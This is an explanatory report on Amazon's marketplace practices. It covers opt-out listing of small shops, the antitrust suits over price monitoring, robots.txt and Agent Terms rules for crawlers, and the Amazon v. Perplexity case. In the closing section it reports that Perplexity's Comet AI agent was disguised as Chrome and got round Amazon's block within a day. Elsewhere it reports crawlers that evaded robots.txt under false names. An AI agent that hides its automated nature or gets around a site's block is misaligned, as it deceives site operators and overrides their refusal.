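An opt-in system would put most of the burden on Amazon, which would have to find each shop, explain the features and wait for an answer. Amazon would also lose the products of owners who never replied, including some who would have been happy to take part. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that Amazon normally works this way, by making brands apply, inviting them or having them set up their own listings. He told Bloomberg that the new approach appeared unprecedented and called it "a very messy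 approach to kickstart this feature".

To opt out, a shop owner has to discover the listings, find the right email address, write to it and check that the pages have gone, while dealing with any orders that come in. The Artisans Cooperative, a group of independent craftspeople, drafted a model opt-out email for its members. Burzio tried Amazon's telephone support instead. A representative asked for her seller account number, which she didn't have, and suggested she open an account and pay $39 a month for support.

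These burdens are small for each shop, but the people who handle them have little time to spare. Hackman works alone and said she might not be able to cope if 100 orders arrived at once. A large retailer might only need someone in its legal department to send one email about an unwanted listing.

There is a reasonable case for an opt-out system. Search engines have always worked in roughly this way, crawling public pages without asking each owner, and most shops are glad of the visitors. If Amazon had needed 400,000 separate agreements, Shop Direct would have grown far more slowly, and many shops would have missed the free exposure they now get.

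The comparison with search engines works fairly well for Shop Direct, which sends customers to the shop's website, but much less well for Buy for Me. A critic whom the Star Tribune interviewed pointed out that people who find a product on Google Shopping still visit the small shop's website, where the owner can see how they behave. Buy for Me customers never go there, so they don't see what else the shop sells. Buy for Me also places orders, which a search engine doesn't do, so a shop can have a parcel to send or a refund to pay before its owner has heard of the programme.

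Some owners might therefore want the links but not the automated purchases. EcommerceBytes found in January that they apparently could not keep only the links, because opting out removed a shop from both features.

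## Amazon's monitoring of prices on rival websites

Amazon was collecting prices from other retailers' websites about ten years before it began listing their products through Shop Direct. Most of what outsiders know comes from two lawsuits. California sued Amazon in 2022, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law, sued with a group of states in September 2023. Amazon denies breaking the law, and neither case has gone to trial. Both sets of plaintiffs quote Amazon's internal documents. These quotations are better evidence than the plaintiffs' own descriptions, though the plaintiffs selected them.

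### From a crawled price to a lost Buy Box

According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Amazon has a Competitive Monitoring Team that constantly crawls the internet for prices. Amazon has estimated that, for thousands of its most popular products, it can detect a price change virtually anywhere online within hours. The software must match each price to the right Amazon listing, and it can easily make mistakes, because a kettle sold with two filters looks much like the same kettle sold alone. The team's matching method is not public, and most of the passage about the team is blacked out in the published complaint.

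The next step depends on who is selling the product on Amazon. Independent sellers set their own prices and pay Amazon fees. Amazon also buys goods wholesale from manufacturers, which it calls vendors, and sets the retail prices of those goods itself.

Amazon applies an algorithm called Select Competitor – Featured Offer Disqualification, or SC-FOD, to independent sellers' offers. It controls access to the Buy Box, the part of a product page with the buttons for buying, which Amazon also calls the featured offer. If Amazon finds the same product for even a penny less at a store on its list of "select competitors", the seller's offer can't appear in the box. If every offer for the product is disqualified, the box disappears. The FTC says Amazon also moves such products down in its search results, hides their prices there and excludes them from sponsored advertisements. Offers outside the Buy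 Box make up less than 3% of purchases on Amazon.

The list of select competitors once contained only the largest online stores. It grew after March 2019, when Amazon stopped applying a contract clause that forbade all its American sellers to charge less elsewhere. Weeks later, Amazon acknowledged in an internal document that its "expectations and policies" had not changed. Contracts still require many sellers of branded goods to ensure that, 95% of the time, their products cost at least as much on other sites as on Amazon. Sellers who fail to do so can lose the right to sell on Amazon.

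Amazon tells a seller what lower price it found but not where. Daily Maverick (2023) described a seller named Thompson who received such a notice and cut his Amazon price by a nickel to get the featured offer back. At other times he raised his price on the competing site, or let his stock there run out so that Amazon no longer saw a difference.

For the goods it sells itself, Amazon uses another algorithm, which matches the lowest price it finds, to the penny. If that price rises, Amazon's price rises too. Jeff Wilke, the former executive who conceived it, called this a "game theory approach" in which Amazon would "never move first" in cutting prices, and predicted that "prices will go up". The reasoning is that if Amazon matches a rival's price cut at once, the rival will gain few customers and earn less from those it already had, so after a few attempts it may stop cutting prices.

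The FTC says Amazon used both methods against Zulily, an online shop for homeware, children's products and women's clothing. In late 2019 Zulily began showing its prices beside Amazon's or Walmart's higher prices for identical products. Zulily was too small to be one of Amazon's usual targets, with about a hundredth of Amazon's American sales, but Amazon assigned members of the monitoring team to watch it. One supplier told Zulily that it had lost the Buy Box on nearly 2,000 products. Zulily stopped showing the comparisons after a few months.

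### An illustration: one kettle on two marketplaces

This example uses made-up figures to illustrate the mechanism the FTC alleges. A seller pays $20 for each kettle. Amazon charges another $20 in commission, storage, delivery and advertising fees, so the seller makes $5 on a kettle priced at $45. A rival marketplace charges $12 for the same services, so the seller can charge $37 there and still make $5. In a normal month, the seller sells 1,000 kettles on Amazon and 100 on the other site, for a profit of $5,500.

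Amazon's crawler reads the $37 price, its software matches the page to the Amazon listing, and the seller loses the Buy Box. Suppose its Amazon sales then fall by 80%. That is the largest drop that sellers described in testimony in the California case, according to Shopifreaks' *Unsealed court documents show Amazon suppressed sellers’ Buy Box access* (2026). The seller can leave its prices alone or get the Buy Box back in one of two ways:

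| Seller's choice | Price on Amazon | Price on other site | Sold on Amazon | Sold on other site | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $45 | $37 | 200 | 100 | $1,500 |
| Cut the Amazon price | $37 | $37 | 1,000 | 100 | –$2,500 |
| Raise the other price | $45 | $45 | 1,000 | 30 | $5,390 |

The seller's best choice by far is to raise its price on the rival marketplace, even though this drives away 70 of the 100 customers there. The remaining 30 pay $8 more than before, and nobody on Amazon pays less. The rival can't fix this by cutting its fees further, because the seller would still have to charge $45 there.

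The outcome depends on the gap in fees. If Amazon also charged $12, the seller could cut its Amazon price to $37 and still make $5 a kettle. Amazon's rule would then have saved 1,000 shoppers $8 each.

Both outcomes occur, and Thompson's nickel is an example of the good one. But Amazon observed in a 2017 memo, which the FTC quotes, that taking away the Buy Box "has not led Sellers to lower their prices". Another seller told Amazon that it would lose $1.70 on every item if it matched the lower price.

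*How Amazon pushes up prices all across the Internet* (Shendruk, 2026), an analysis published in October, reports that Amazon's share of sellers' revenue rose from about 19% in 2014 to close to half for many sellers today. The figures come from a campaign group and the FTC, so they don't independently support the FTC's case. Shendruk also notes that Amazon's basic commission, usually 15%, is in line with what eBay and Walmart charge. The rest of Amazon's share pays for services such as warehousing, delivery and advertising, some of which sellers would otherwise have to buy elsewhere. The FTC responds that sellers have little choice, because they need Amazon's delivery service to qualify for Prime.

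The FTC and the states put the total cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year, according to *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026), which does not explain how they calculated it. Some independent evidence suggests that rules of this kind raise prices. *The real antitrust case against Amazon* (Singh, 2026) cites research on European booking sites, which used to forbid hotels from charging less on the hotels' own websites. By comparing countries that banned such clauses with countries that did not, the researchers estimated that a complete ban lowers prices by up to 4%. Hotel rooms differ from the goods sold on Amazon, where the effect could be larger or smaller.

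### Emails released in 2026

California's newer evidence mostly concerns vendors. In February 2026 the state asked the court for a preliminary injunction, and on 20 April it released a largely unredacted copy of that request, which quotes emails between Amazon and its vendors. The California Attorney General's *Naming Names* (2026) summarises several of the exchanges.

In one exchange, Amazon sent Levi's the links to khaki trousers that Walmart was selling for between $25.47 and $26.99, and hoped that these could "get resolved" within days. Levi's replied the next day that it had talked to Walmart, which was raising the price of one style back to $29.99. Amazon then confirmed that it was charging $29.99 too. In another exchange, Amazon had stopped offering Allergan's eye drops after matching a price of $13.59. Allergan sent a screenshot showing that Walmart was back at $16.99, and Amazon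 restored the Buy Box at $16.99.

Amazon first raised its prices on a brand of pet treats. The vendor, GlobalOne, told the pet shop Chewy about the increase and asked it to raise its prices too. Chewy did so the same day for more than ten products.

California argues that these emails show Amazon and its competitors agreeing on prices through a supplier they had in common. The FTC's account of the algorithms lacks this element, and software can copy a rival's price without the rival's cooperation. 6abc's *CA says Amazon pressured retailers to boost prices on their websites* reports the state's claim that the process often began when Amazon spotted a product selling for less elsewhere.

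The state also released testimony from independent sellers. Mayer Handler, who owns the clothing company Leveret, described an October 2022 email telling him that one of his products could no longer be a featured offer, according to Slashdot's *Newly Unsealed Records Reveal Amazon's Price-Fixing Tactics*. Shopifreaks mentions deposition testimony that the product was one cent cheaper at Walmart.

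California's filing describes dozens of specific cases that are hard to explain away, but the state picked them, so they don't show how often Amazon's staff behaved like this. They also provide little information about the monitoring technology Amazon uses today. The campaign group ILSR (2026) argues that Amazon's price tracking has "almost certainly" become more sophisticated since 2023, which is probably right but is a guess.

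### Amazon's defence

Amazon argues in a 2023 court filing, quoted by Digital Commerce 360, that the practices under attack "benefit consumers and are the essence of competition". It says its pricing rules are about customer trust, presumably because a shopper who buys a $45 kettle from the most prominent spot on the page, and then sees it elsewhere for $37, will blame Amazon. A shop has no obvious duty to promote an offer it knows is bad.

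Protecting customer trust is a reasonable defence of withholding the Buy Box, though a shopper who finds no Buy Box doesn't learn where the cheaper kettle is. The defence fits some of Amazon's other conduct less well, since protecting trust would hardly require Amazon to ask a supplier to get Walmart to raise its price.

ARY News' *Amazon's collusion drove up consumer prices, California says, citing new evidence* reports that after the April release, Amazon said California was trying to distract from the weakness of its case and that others consistently identify Amazon as America's lowest-priced online retailer. In August, responding to a different FTC suit about advertising, Amazon (2026) said it works to make sure its retail and grocery prices "meet or beat" those of other retailers. Amazon could be the cheapest shop and still have broken the law, because the plaintiffs complain that prices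 are higher everywhere than they would otherwise be. For example, if every rival has to charge at least $45, Amazon can charge $45 and truthfully say that nobody beats its price.

The monitoring itself is easier for Amazon to defend, because retailers routinely watch one another's prices. Zulily had to know Amazon's prices to display them. Jet.com, a would-be rival that Walmart bought, eventually matched the lowest price elsewhere on the web. The FTC also describes a competing marketplace that built software to help sellers keep their prices there in line with Amazon's.

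### Where the cases stand

The FTC, 18 states and Puerto Rico are suing Amazon in federal court in Seattle, before Judge John H. Chun. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) records that he dismissed part of the case in September 2024 and three more counts in March 2025, but refused in April 2025 to decide the rest in Amazon's favour before trial. Each side filed its last major requests on 16 October 2026 and answered the other's on 25 November. Replies are due on 23 December, and a trial without a jury should begin on 29 March 2027.

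In April 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court denied Amazon an early victory in California's case because it first had to resolve factual disputes about the featured offer policy (PYMNTS, 2026). In August a judge refused California's request for a preliminary injunction. Law360's *Amazon Beats Calif. AG's 'Ill-Conceived' Injunction Bid* reports that the judge criticised a "last-minute request" about conduct that the state had not shown to be continuing. The ruling did not decide whether the conduct was legal when it happened.

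The California trial was scheduled for 19 January 2027, but the judge has since called January unrealistic, and no new date is known. The delay could affect the federal case too. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, Amazon and the FTC have argued over whether the federal trial can keep its late March date.

Shoppers are also suing Amazon, saying its policies made them pay more for goods from independent sellers on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces. In October a federal judge in Seattle let part of their case proceed as a class action, according to Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit*.

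### Collecting prices and using them

Neither the FTC nor California treats reading a competitor's prices as the offence. The FTC calls the monitoring the "foundation" of the scheme, but its claims of illegality concern what Amazon does afterwards to sellers and rivals, and Amazon's rules on delivery. It describes Zulily's display of Amazon's prices as "a classic form of price competition". The injunction California requested would have stopped Amazon from fixing prices, discussing other retailers' prices with vendors and demanding money from vendors to cover the cost of price matching. According to the California Attorney General's summary, the state did not ask for the crawling to end.

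The algorithm that copies rivals' prices is the hardest practice to distinguish from ordinary competition. It punishes no seller and needs no agreement, and people normally want shops to match a competitor's discount. The FTC has to show that copying every price change, and never going lower, helped Amazon keep a monopoly. That seems harder to prove than the harm from taking away a seller's Buy Box, and Amazon could plausibly win on one claim and lose on the other.

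Amazon is not known to plan to use the World Product Graph database for pricing, so how these cases apply to it is an inference. Under their theories, crawling product pages to learn which filter fits which kettle would raise few problems in competition law. But Amazon could later use the prices its crawler also collected. Whether a website's owner could object to the crawling is a separate legal question.

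If Amazon used the planned database to monitor prices, the existing rules could reach much further. Amazon's estimate of what it can detect within hours covers thousands of popular products, whereas the database would cover nearly everything on sale. The database would probably also make it easier to recognise the same product under two different names. Shoppers would gain if Amazon used it to match more discounts or point them to cheaper offers at other shops, but they would lose if it led more sellers to raise their prices elsewhere.

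Amazon's price monitoring may affect even small shops that don't sell on Amazon, because their suppliers may have a Buy Box to lose. The FTC says that in 2019 Amazon penalised a brand because another retailer had priced the brand's product below the brand's own price on Amazon. The brand promised to "fix the prices at the other Retailers". A manufacturer that sells a kettle on Amazon for $50 could likewise ask a shop charging $45 to raise its price.

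The product feeds in the plan carry a different risk. A brand can safely tell Amazon the size and ingredients of its own products. But if its feed also included what Target intends to charge next month, Amazon would be getting a competitor's private plans from a shared supplier. That would be much closer to what California alleges than collecting anything a crawler could find on a public page.

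## Amazon's rules for other companies' crawlers, and for its own

One seller complained under Amazon's seller forum notice *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* that the company was "busy scraping other sites" to check prices while sellers "can't even scrape our own listings". Amazon's contracts do forbid that kind of scraping, and the company uses its robots.txt file to ask roughly a hundred crawlers to stay away. Amazon also publishes rules for its own crawlers, and other websites can refuse most of these crawlers.

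### Names added to Amazon's robots.txt

Amazon had already barred some OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity crawlers by late July 2025, when it added Google's AI agents to the file. PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools* credits the news to The Information, which reported it on 30 July. According to MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents*, Jan Caerels, a search specialist at the travel company TUI, explained the new rules on LinkedIn, and the e-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas shared his post.

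Three weeks later, Kaziukėnas noticed that Amazon had blocked six more bots. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) lists the French AI company Mistral among their owners. Kaziukėnas thought Amazon was too late to stop AI companies from training on its data, because ChatGPT and others already had it. He also thought that if AI shopping was the future, Amazon wanted to build it itself.

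In November 2025 Amazon added two more of OpenAI's crawlers to those it bans in its robots.txt file, Modern Retail (2025) reported. ChatGPT-User fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for OpenAI's search engine. Amazon had previously banned GPTBot, which collects training data. The ChatGPT-User ban could keep Amazon's current prices out of ChatGPT's answers to shoppers. The GPTBot ban does little to hide those prices, since they may well change before the next model comes out. OpenAI's researchers estimated that its live crawlers help with around 50 million shopping queries a day. But OpenAI reserves the right to ignore robots.txt when a user starts the fetch, so the ChatGPT-User ban, which probably matters most to Amazon, may have no effect.

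Amazon was blocking 47 bots by December 2025, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Faces 'Leader's Dilemma'*, which summarises a CNBC report. Slobodan Manic, a columnist at Search Engine Journal, then examined a copy of the file from 22 September 2026. TwojePC's *Sklep zablokował agenta AI* (2026) reports that he found 101 groups of rules, 100 of which closed the entire site. Two of them amount to this:

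```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: GoogleAgent-Shopping
Disallow: /
```

Every address on a website begins with a slash after the domain name, so a lone slash covers all of them. The second rule applies only to Google's shopping agent, not to Googlebot, which collects pages for Google's ordinary search results.

Published accounts of the file don't list the search crawlers that Amazon still admits, but they don't name Googlebot or Microsoft's Bingbot among the banned ones either. The only group of rules without a full ban is probably the general one, for crawlers the file doesn't name, which would let both read product pages. Amazon has good reason to admit them. Most online shoppers begin their research on Google, according to Morgan Stanley, and a search result sends them to a page where Amazon can show them advertisements, a business Modern Retail puts at $56 billion. A chatbot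 that reads the same page may answer a shopper's question without sending them to Amazon.

Amazon did not list Meta's Muse in its September robots.txt file because Muse has no name of its own, as Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Amazon instead relied on its contract with customers to block Muse.

### What the contracts forbid

The 30 May 2025 version of Amazon's *Conditions of Use* allows people to use the store for personal, non-commercial purposes. This permission excludes "any collection and use of any product listings, descriptions, or prices", as well as any use of robots or data mining. Nobody may visit the store or copy its contents for a commercial purpose without Amazon's written consent.

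Read literally, the Conditions forbid the kettle shop's owner from looking up a rival kettle on Amazon and writing down its price. They also make no exception for search engines, so unless Amazon's robots.txt counts as written consent, they forbid crawling that Amazon appears to welcome.

The Agent Terms, a separate part of the Conditions, cover software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for someone else. They apply to anyone who uses such software on Amazon or enables it to access the site, so as written they cover both the shopper and the developer. An agent must include "Agent/" and its name in the user agent string of every request. It may not imitate the speed or pattern of human typing and browsing, and it must reply truthfully to any question about whether it is a computer. It may not solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from computers, even if it can.

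An agent that follows all these rules is very easy to block and still has no right to access Amazon's site. Amazon can restrict any agent at its sole discretion, and the agent must stay away once Amazon asks.

Amazon had the Agent Terms in place before it added Google's agents to robots.txt, though it is not known when it first wrote them. *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records a newer version dated 14 August 2026. According to its automated summary, Amazon now sends most disputes with users to arbitration instead of the courts in King County, Washington. A customer who disagreed with Amazon about her shopping agent would probably have to argue her case before an arbitrator. A separate ConductAtlas page shows that the new version still required agents to identify themselves.

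#### The seller agreement

Another contract, the Business Solutions Agreement, covers Amazon's independent sellers. According to SellerSprite's *Amazon's BSA Agent Policy* (2026), Amazon announced changes to it on 17 February 2026 and gave sellers 15 days' notice. Continuing to use Amazon's selling services after 4 March counted as accepting the changes.

The agreement now has an Agent Policy, which requires agents to identify themselves as automated, comply with the policy at all times and stop if Amazon asks. Another new clause bars sellers from using Amazon's materials to train AI models, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*. That headline overstates the change, because sellers can still use agents that meet the conditions until Amazon asks them to stop.

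Sellers worried more about which software the policy covers than about its three duties. One asked on the forum about ordinary software that collects new orders and sends tracking details back to Amazon. Another used an outside service to claim reimbursements from Amazon and asked whether it counted as an agent. Amazon's notice refers to "automated software or AI agents", which could easily cover both, and SellerSprite warns that the policy applies even to a simple automation script. The first seller to reply found that Amazon's link to the policy led to the wrong page.

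### Amazon's crawlers

Amazon's documentation for website owners, last changed on 26 October 2026, covers three crawlers, each with its own name and purpose. Amazon describes a crawler for product details on a page for its suppliers, and the crawler its advertising business uses on another page.

| Crawler | Purpose, according to Amazon | Does it follow robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | Improves Amazon's products and services, and may supply training data for its AI models | Yes |
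| Amzn-SearchBot | Supplies search features in products such as Alexa, but not training data for generative AI | Yes |
| Amzn-User | Fetches live information for a user's request, but not training data for generative AI | Not always |
| AmazonProductDiscoverybot | Collects public product details from the websites of Amazon's selling partners | Yes |
| AmazonAdBot | Checks the content of pages that request Amazon's advertisements | Yes |

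To keep out the four that might read its product pages for Amazon's store or assistants, the kettle shop could write:

```
User-agent: Amazonbot
User-agent: Amzn-SearchBot
User-agent: Amzn-User
User-agent: AmazonProductDiscoverybot
Disallow: /
```

The shop needs to list all four names because Amazon treats each crawler's settings separately. If the shop allowed other search crawlers, such as Googlebot, but didn't mention Amzn-SearchBot, Amazon would give Amzn-SearchBot the same access as the others.

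AmazonProductDiscoverybot checks robots.txt every hour. Amazon says its three general crawlers take about 24 hours to reflect a change, but also that they may use a saved copy from the last 30 days, longer than the 24 hours in the internet standard. If they can't fetch the file, they act as if it didn't exist, so a fault on a shop's server could reopen pages the shop had closed. None of the four supports "crawl-delay", which asks crawlers to wait between requests, so a shop can use robots.txt to block them but not to slow them down.

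Site owners can also use a "noarchive" label in a page's code to tell Amazon's general crawlers not to use that page for model training. Amazon publishes these crawlers' network addresses so that shops can distinguish the real Amazonbot from software impersonating it. Sites that admit Amazonbot may qualify for a programme with a "+1% affiliate commission boost" on eligible sales. According to Known Agents' *What is Amazonbot?*, 18% of the leading websites it tracks have robots.txt rules for Amazonbot.

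#### Requests on a user's behalf

Amzn-User is the main exception to Amazon's promise to follow robots.txt. It may fetch a web page when a customer asks Alexa something that needs current information. Amazon says that because a user can start these requests, the crawler "may not follow all robots.txt directives". The documentation doesn't list which directives it may ignore, so a retailer that uses robots.txt to block Amzn-User can't be sure the block will work.

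The rules for Buy for Me, whose agent fills in other shops' checkout forms, are harder to establish. Known Agents' *What is AmazonBuyForMe?* lists the agent as not expected to follow robots.txt, whereas Botcrawl's *Amazon Buy For Me* says it does. Botcrawl gives its user agent string as "Agent/AmazonBuyForMe", the format Amazon demands of others. But cside, a company that sells tools for detecting such agents, says it uses a standard browser's string, which would make it look like an ordinary customer. Amazon has published no method for verifying the agent, so a shop can't settle the question from its own logs. The dependable way for a shop to refuse is still to send Amazon the email that the Artisans Cooperative drafted for its members.

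#### World Product Graph and price monitoring

It is not known which crawler World Product Graph would use. AmazonProductDiscoverybot already does the most similar work, but Amazon says it visits only the websites of Amazon's selling partners, and the plan also includes retailers that sell nothing on Amazon. Amazonbot's stated purpose is broad enough to cover almost anything. If Amazon launched a crawler under a new name, the kettle shop's rule, which lists four names, wouldn't apply to it.

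Amazon's descriptions of its crawlers don't mention price monitoring. In xena's May 2026 forum thread *Amazonbot is finally respecting robots.txt*, a commenter pointed out that a seller could use robots.txt to hide a lower price on its own website from Amazon. Either Amazon accepts that gap in its monitoring or it collects prices some other way.

### Complaints from website owners

Early in 2025 the software developer Xe Iaso found that AI crawler traffic from Amazon was repeatedly taking a code-hosting server offline. Ars Technica's *Open source devs say AI crawlers dominate traffic* (2025) reports that Iaso changed robots.txt and blocked known crawlers by name, but the requests kept coming under false names and from home internet addresses. Iaso eventually built Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's computer solve a small calculation before it can load a page. Disguised requests are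 hard to trace, so some of this traffic may not have been Amazon's.

The thread that xena started contains similar complaints. One owner reported 750 GiB of traffic to public code in a month from software that identified itself as Amazonbot. The owner of a weather website, who rented servers from Amazon, said the crawler was fetching pages that robots.txt disallowed, and eventually used Amazon's firewall service to block it.

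Amazon is not known to have answered the individual complaints. The closest it came was an email telling site owners that from 15 June 2026 it would manage their preferences for Amazonbot "solely through the industry-standard directives". Until then, owners could send Amazon requests by hand. The change means they don't have to write to Amazon, but it also suggests that robots.txt alone had not always been enough.

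In another complaint, *Tell HN*, the forum user pera described catching Amazon's search crawler, Amzn-SearchBot, in a trap on a personal website. The trap was a fake code repository containing web addresses that no human visitor would have reason to request, and requests for them came from the crawler's IP addresses. The site's robots.txt named Amazonbot, but Amazon has separate settings for the two crawlers, so this rule wouldn't necessarily apply to Amzn-SearchBot. The crawler may therefore have followed Amazon's published rules while doing what the site's owner thought was forbidden.

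### The two sets of rules compared

Amazon's rules for other companies and for itself are most consistent for bulk crawling by named crawlers. Amazon asks GPTBot to obey a ban in its robots.txt and promises that Amazonbot will obey the same kind of ban on other sites. Its documented crawlers also identify themselves, as Amazon requires other companies' agents to do. The complaints give some reason to doubt that Amazon's crawlers always behave as promised.

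Amazon's rules for its own crawlers differ from its rules for others when a crawler fetches a page in response to a user's question. ChatGPT-User and Amzn-User do nearly the same job in these cases, but Amazon bars ChatGPT-User from its whole store while allowing Amzn-User to disregard some of the rules on other websites. OpenAI claims a similar exception for its own fetcher, so Amazon's position is not unusual among companies that run such software. Fewer companies claim the exception and also try to deny it to others.

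Amazon also treats a lack of explicit permission differently on other sites than in its own store. Its crawlers may read a site that has not objected, and its search crawler can rely on permission the site gave to someone else. The Conditions of Use for Amazon's own store prohibit every robot that lacks consent, including a new company's crawler that the store's robots.txt doesn't name. If the kettle shop copied that prohibition into its own terms, Amazon's crawler documentation would not commit Amazonbot to following it. The shop would also have to put the ban in robots.txt and list Amazon's crawlers one by one.

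## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a shopper's AI agent is an intruder

Amazon's Agent Terms require a shopper's agent to identify itself and to leave when Amazon asks. The AI search company Perplexity would not label the agent in its Comet browser, and in November 2025 Amazon sued it under the CFAA, the federal anti-hacking law. A trial judge sided with Amazon in March 2026. In August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, overturned her order because it thought the shopper, not Perplexity, was probably entering Amazon's computers. The case is ongoing.

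### Amazon's warnings and its lawsuit

The dispute began before Comet. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, Perplexity was already buying goods from Amazon for its customers in November 2024, through a feature called Buy with Pro. It placed the orders from a few Amazon accounts that it ran. Amazon objected that this broke the terms of its Prime membership and that customers might struggle to return things bought through Perplexity's accounts. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

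Perplexity's Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome, and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. In early August 2025, Amazon found the Assistant operating in its store. Amazon says Perplexity had tried to hide this by making Comet identify itself as Google Chrome. Amazon told Perplexity's chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, that agents had to identify themselves. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that he falsely denied Comet was "agentic".

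Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Amazon says that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. Kaba's letter of 31 October gave him until 5 p.m. the following Monday to comply, and Amazon sued in federal court in San Francisco the day after the deadline.

In its complaint against Perplexity, Amazon argued that a trespass is just as unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025). Perplexity replied in a blog post that Amazon was "blocking user choice with litigious bullying", Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported.

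Most of this history comes from Amazon, and no court has held a trial on it. But nobody seems to dispute that Perplexity chose not to label the agent.

### What "access" means under the CFAA

Amazon relied on section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's summary of the case, lists what a company has to prove to win a civil claim under it. In Amazon's case, it would have to show that:

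- Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer;
- it did so without authorization, or went beyond the authorization it had;
- it obtained information by doing so;
- the information came from a "protected computer";
- Amazon lost at least $5,000 in a single year as a result.

Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce, so Amazon's servers qualify. Amazon counts as losses the time it spent tracing Comet and building barriers against it. Kaba cites an earlier case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a judge allowed Facebook to count the cost of an investigation. The main dispute is over access and authorization.

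The Supreme Court interpreted both words in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a police sergeant who took money to search a licence plate database. It described access as entering a computer system or part of one, such as a folder or a database. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, the Court also held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter areas that are off limits to them, but not when they look at permitted information for an improper purpose. The sergeant had permission to use the database, so he had not violated the CFAA.

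*Van Buren* doesn't address who enters a website when a shopper, a browser and an AI company are all involved. To answer that, the appeals court examined how the Assistant works. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the Assistant's steps, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description.

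Suppose the woman with the drawer full of limescale filters is signed in to Amazon in Comet, and asks the Assistant to find a kettle that takes them:

1. Her browser requests a page from Amazon's servers, and Amazon sends it to her computer.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction, such as to open the third search result.
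4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which requests the next page from Amazon.

This repeats until the kettle is in her basket. The Assistant can't navigate the store without Perplexity's servers, but those servers never exchange messages with Amazon's.

Perplexity argued that it had not "gained entry" to Amazon's systems, because none of its computers had contacted them. It also argued that any intent to enter password-protected pages, such as the checkout, was the user's, since the user had told the Assistant what to do. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) describes the company's argument that an agent sent to shop on Amazon does nothing different from a person using a web browser.

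Amazon, by contrast, said in a December 2025 filing that the agent "exists on Perplexity's system" and sends and receives the messages, even if they pass through a user's computer, according to MLex's summary in *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025). MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that, on appeal, Amazon compared Perplexity's users to intermediaries between the two companies.

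Both descriptions have some merit. A man who tells a friend over the phone which shelf to look on hasn't entered the shop. But the comparison weakens if the friend follows every instruction without thinking and the man can see whatever she sees.

### The March injunction and Facebook v. Power Ventures

Judge Maxine Chesney held a hearing in March 2026, issued a tentative ruling for Amazon and granted the preliminary injunction on 9 March. She thought it was a close question. In a short written order, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

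Whether the customers' permission was enough depended on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media accounts, and it caused messages to go out on Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook told the company by letter to stop and tried to block it, but Power Ventures carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the CFAA and said "technological gamesmanship" would not excuse the company once Facebook had withdrawn permission.

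Perplexity's conduct, as Amazon describes it, is very similar. In both cases, the users consented, the website objected, and the other company worked around a block. Kaba's letter quotes the line about gamesmanship, so Amazon had the precedent in mind before it sued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) says Chesney extended to AI agents the principle that a platform can revoke a third party's access regardless of what its users want.

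Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems, and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there and certify that it had done so, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order covered the password-protected parts of the store, so the Assistant could apparently still read public product pages.

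Perplexity never had to obey the injunction. Chesney refused to suspend it for the whole appeal but gave the company seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit to do so. On 17 March, the day the order was due to take effect, Circuit Judges Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay put it on hold, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

McCarthy (2026), in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a guest post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, called the injunction "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents after *Van Buren*. That is a little unfair to Chesney, who had to follow *Power Ventures*, a precedent that nearly decides the case if Perplexity does access Amazon's computers. But the order doesn't do enough to establish that Perplexity accesses them, which was the central issue on appeal.

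### The briefs on appeal

Perplexity filed its opening brief on 1 April. Besides arguing about access, it accused Amazon of trying to stifle rivals to its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon replied three weeks later that Comet was "a textbook violation" of the law.

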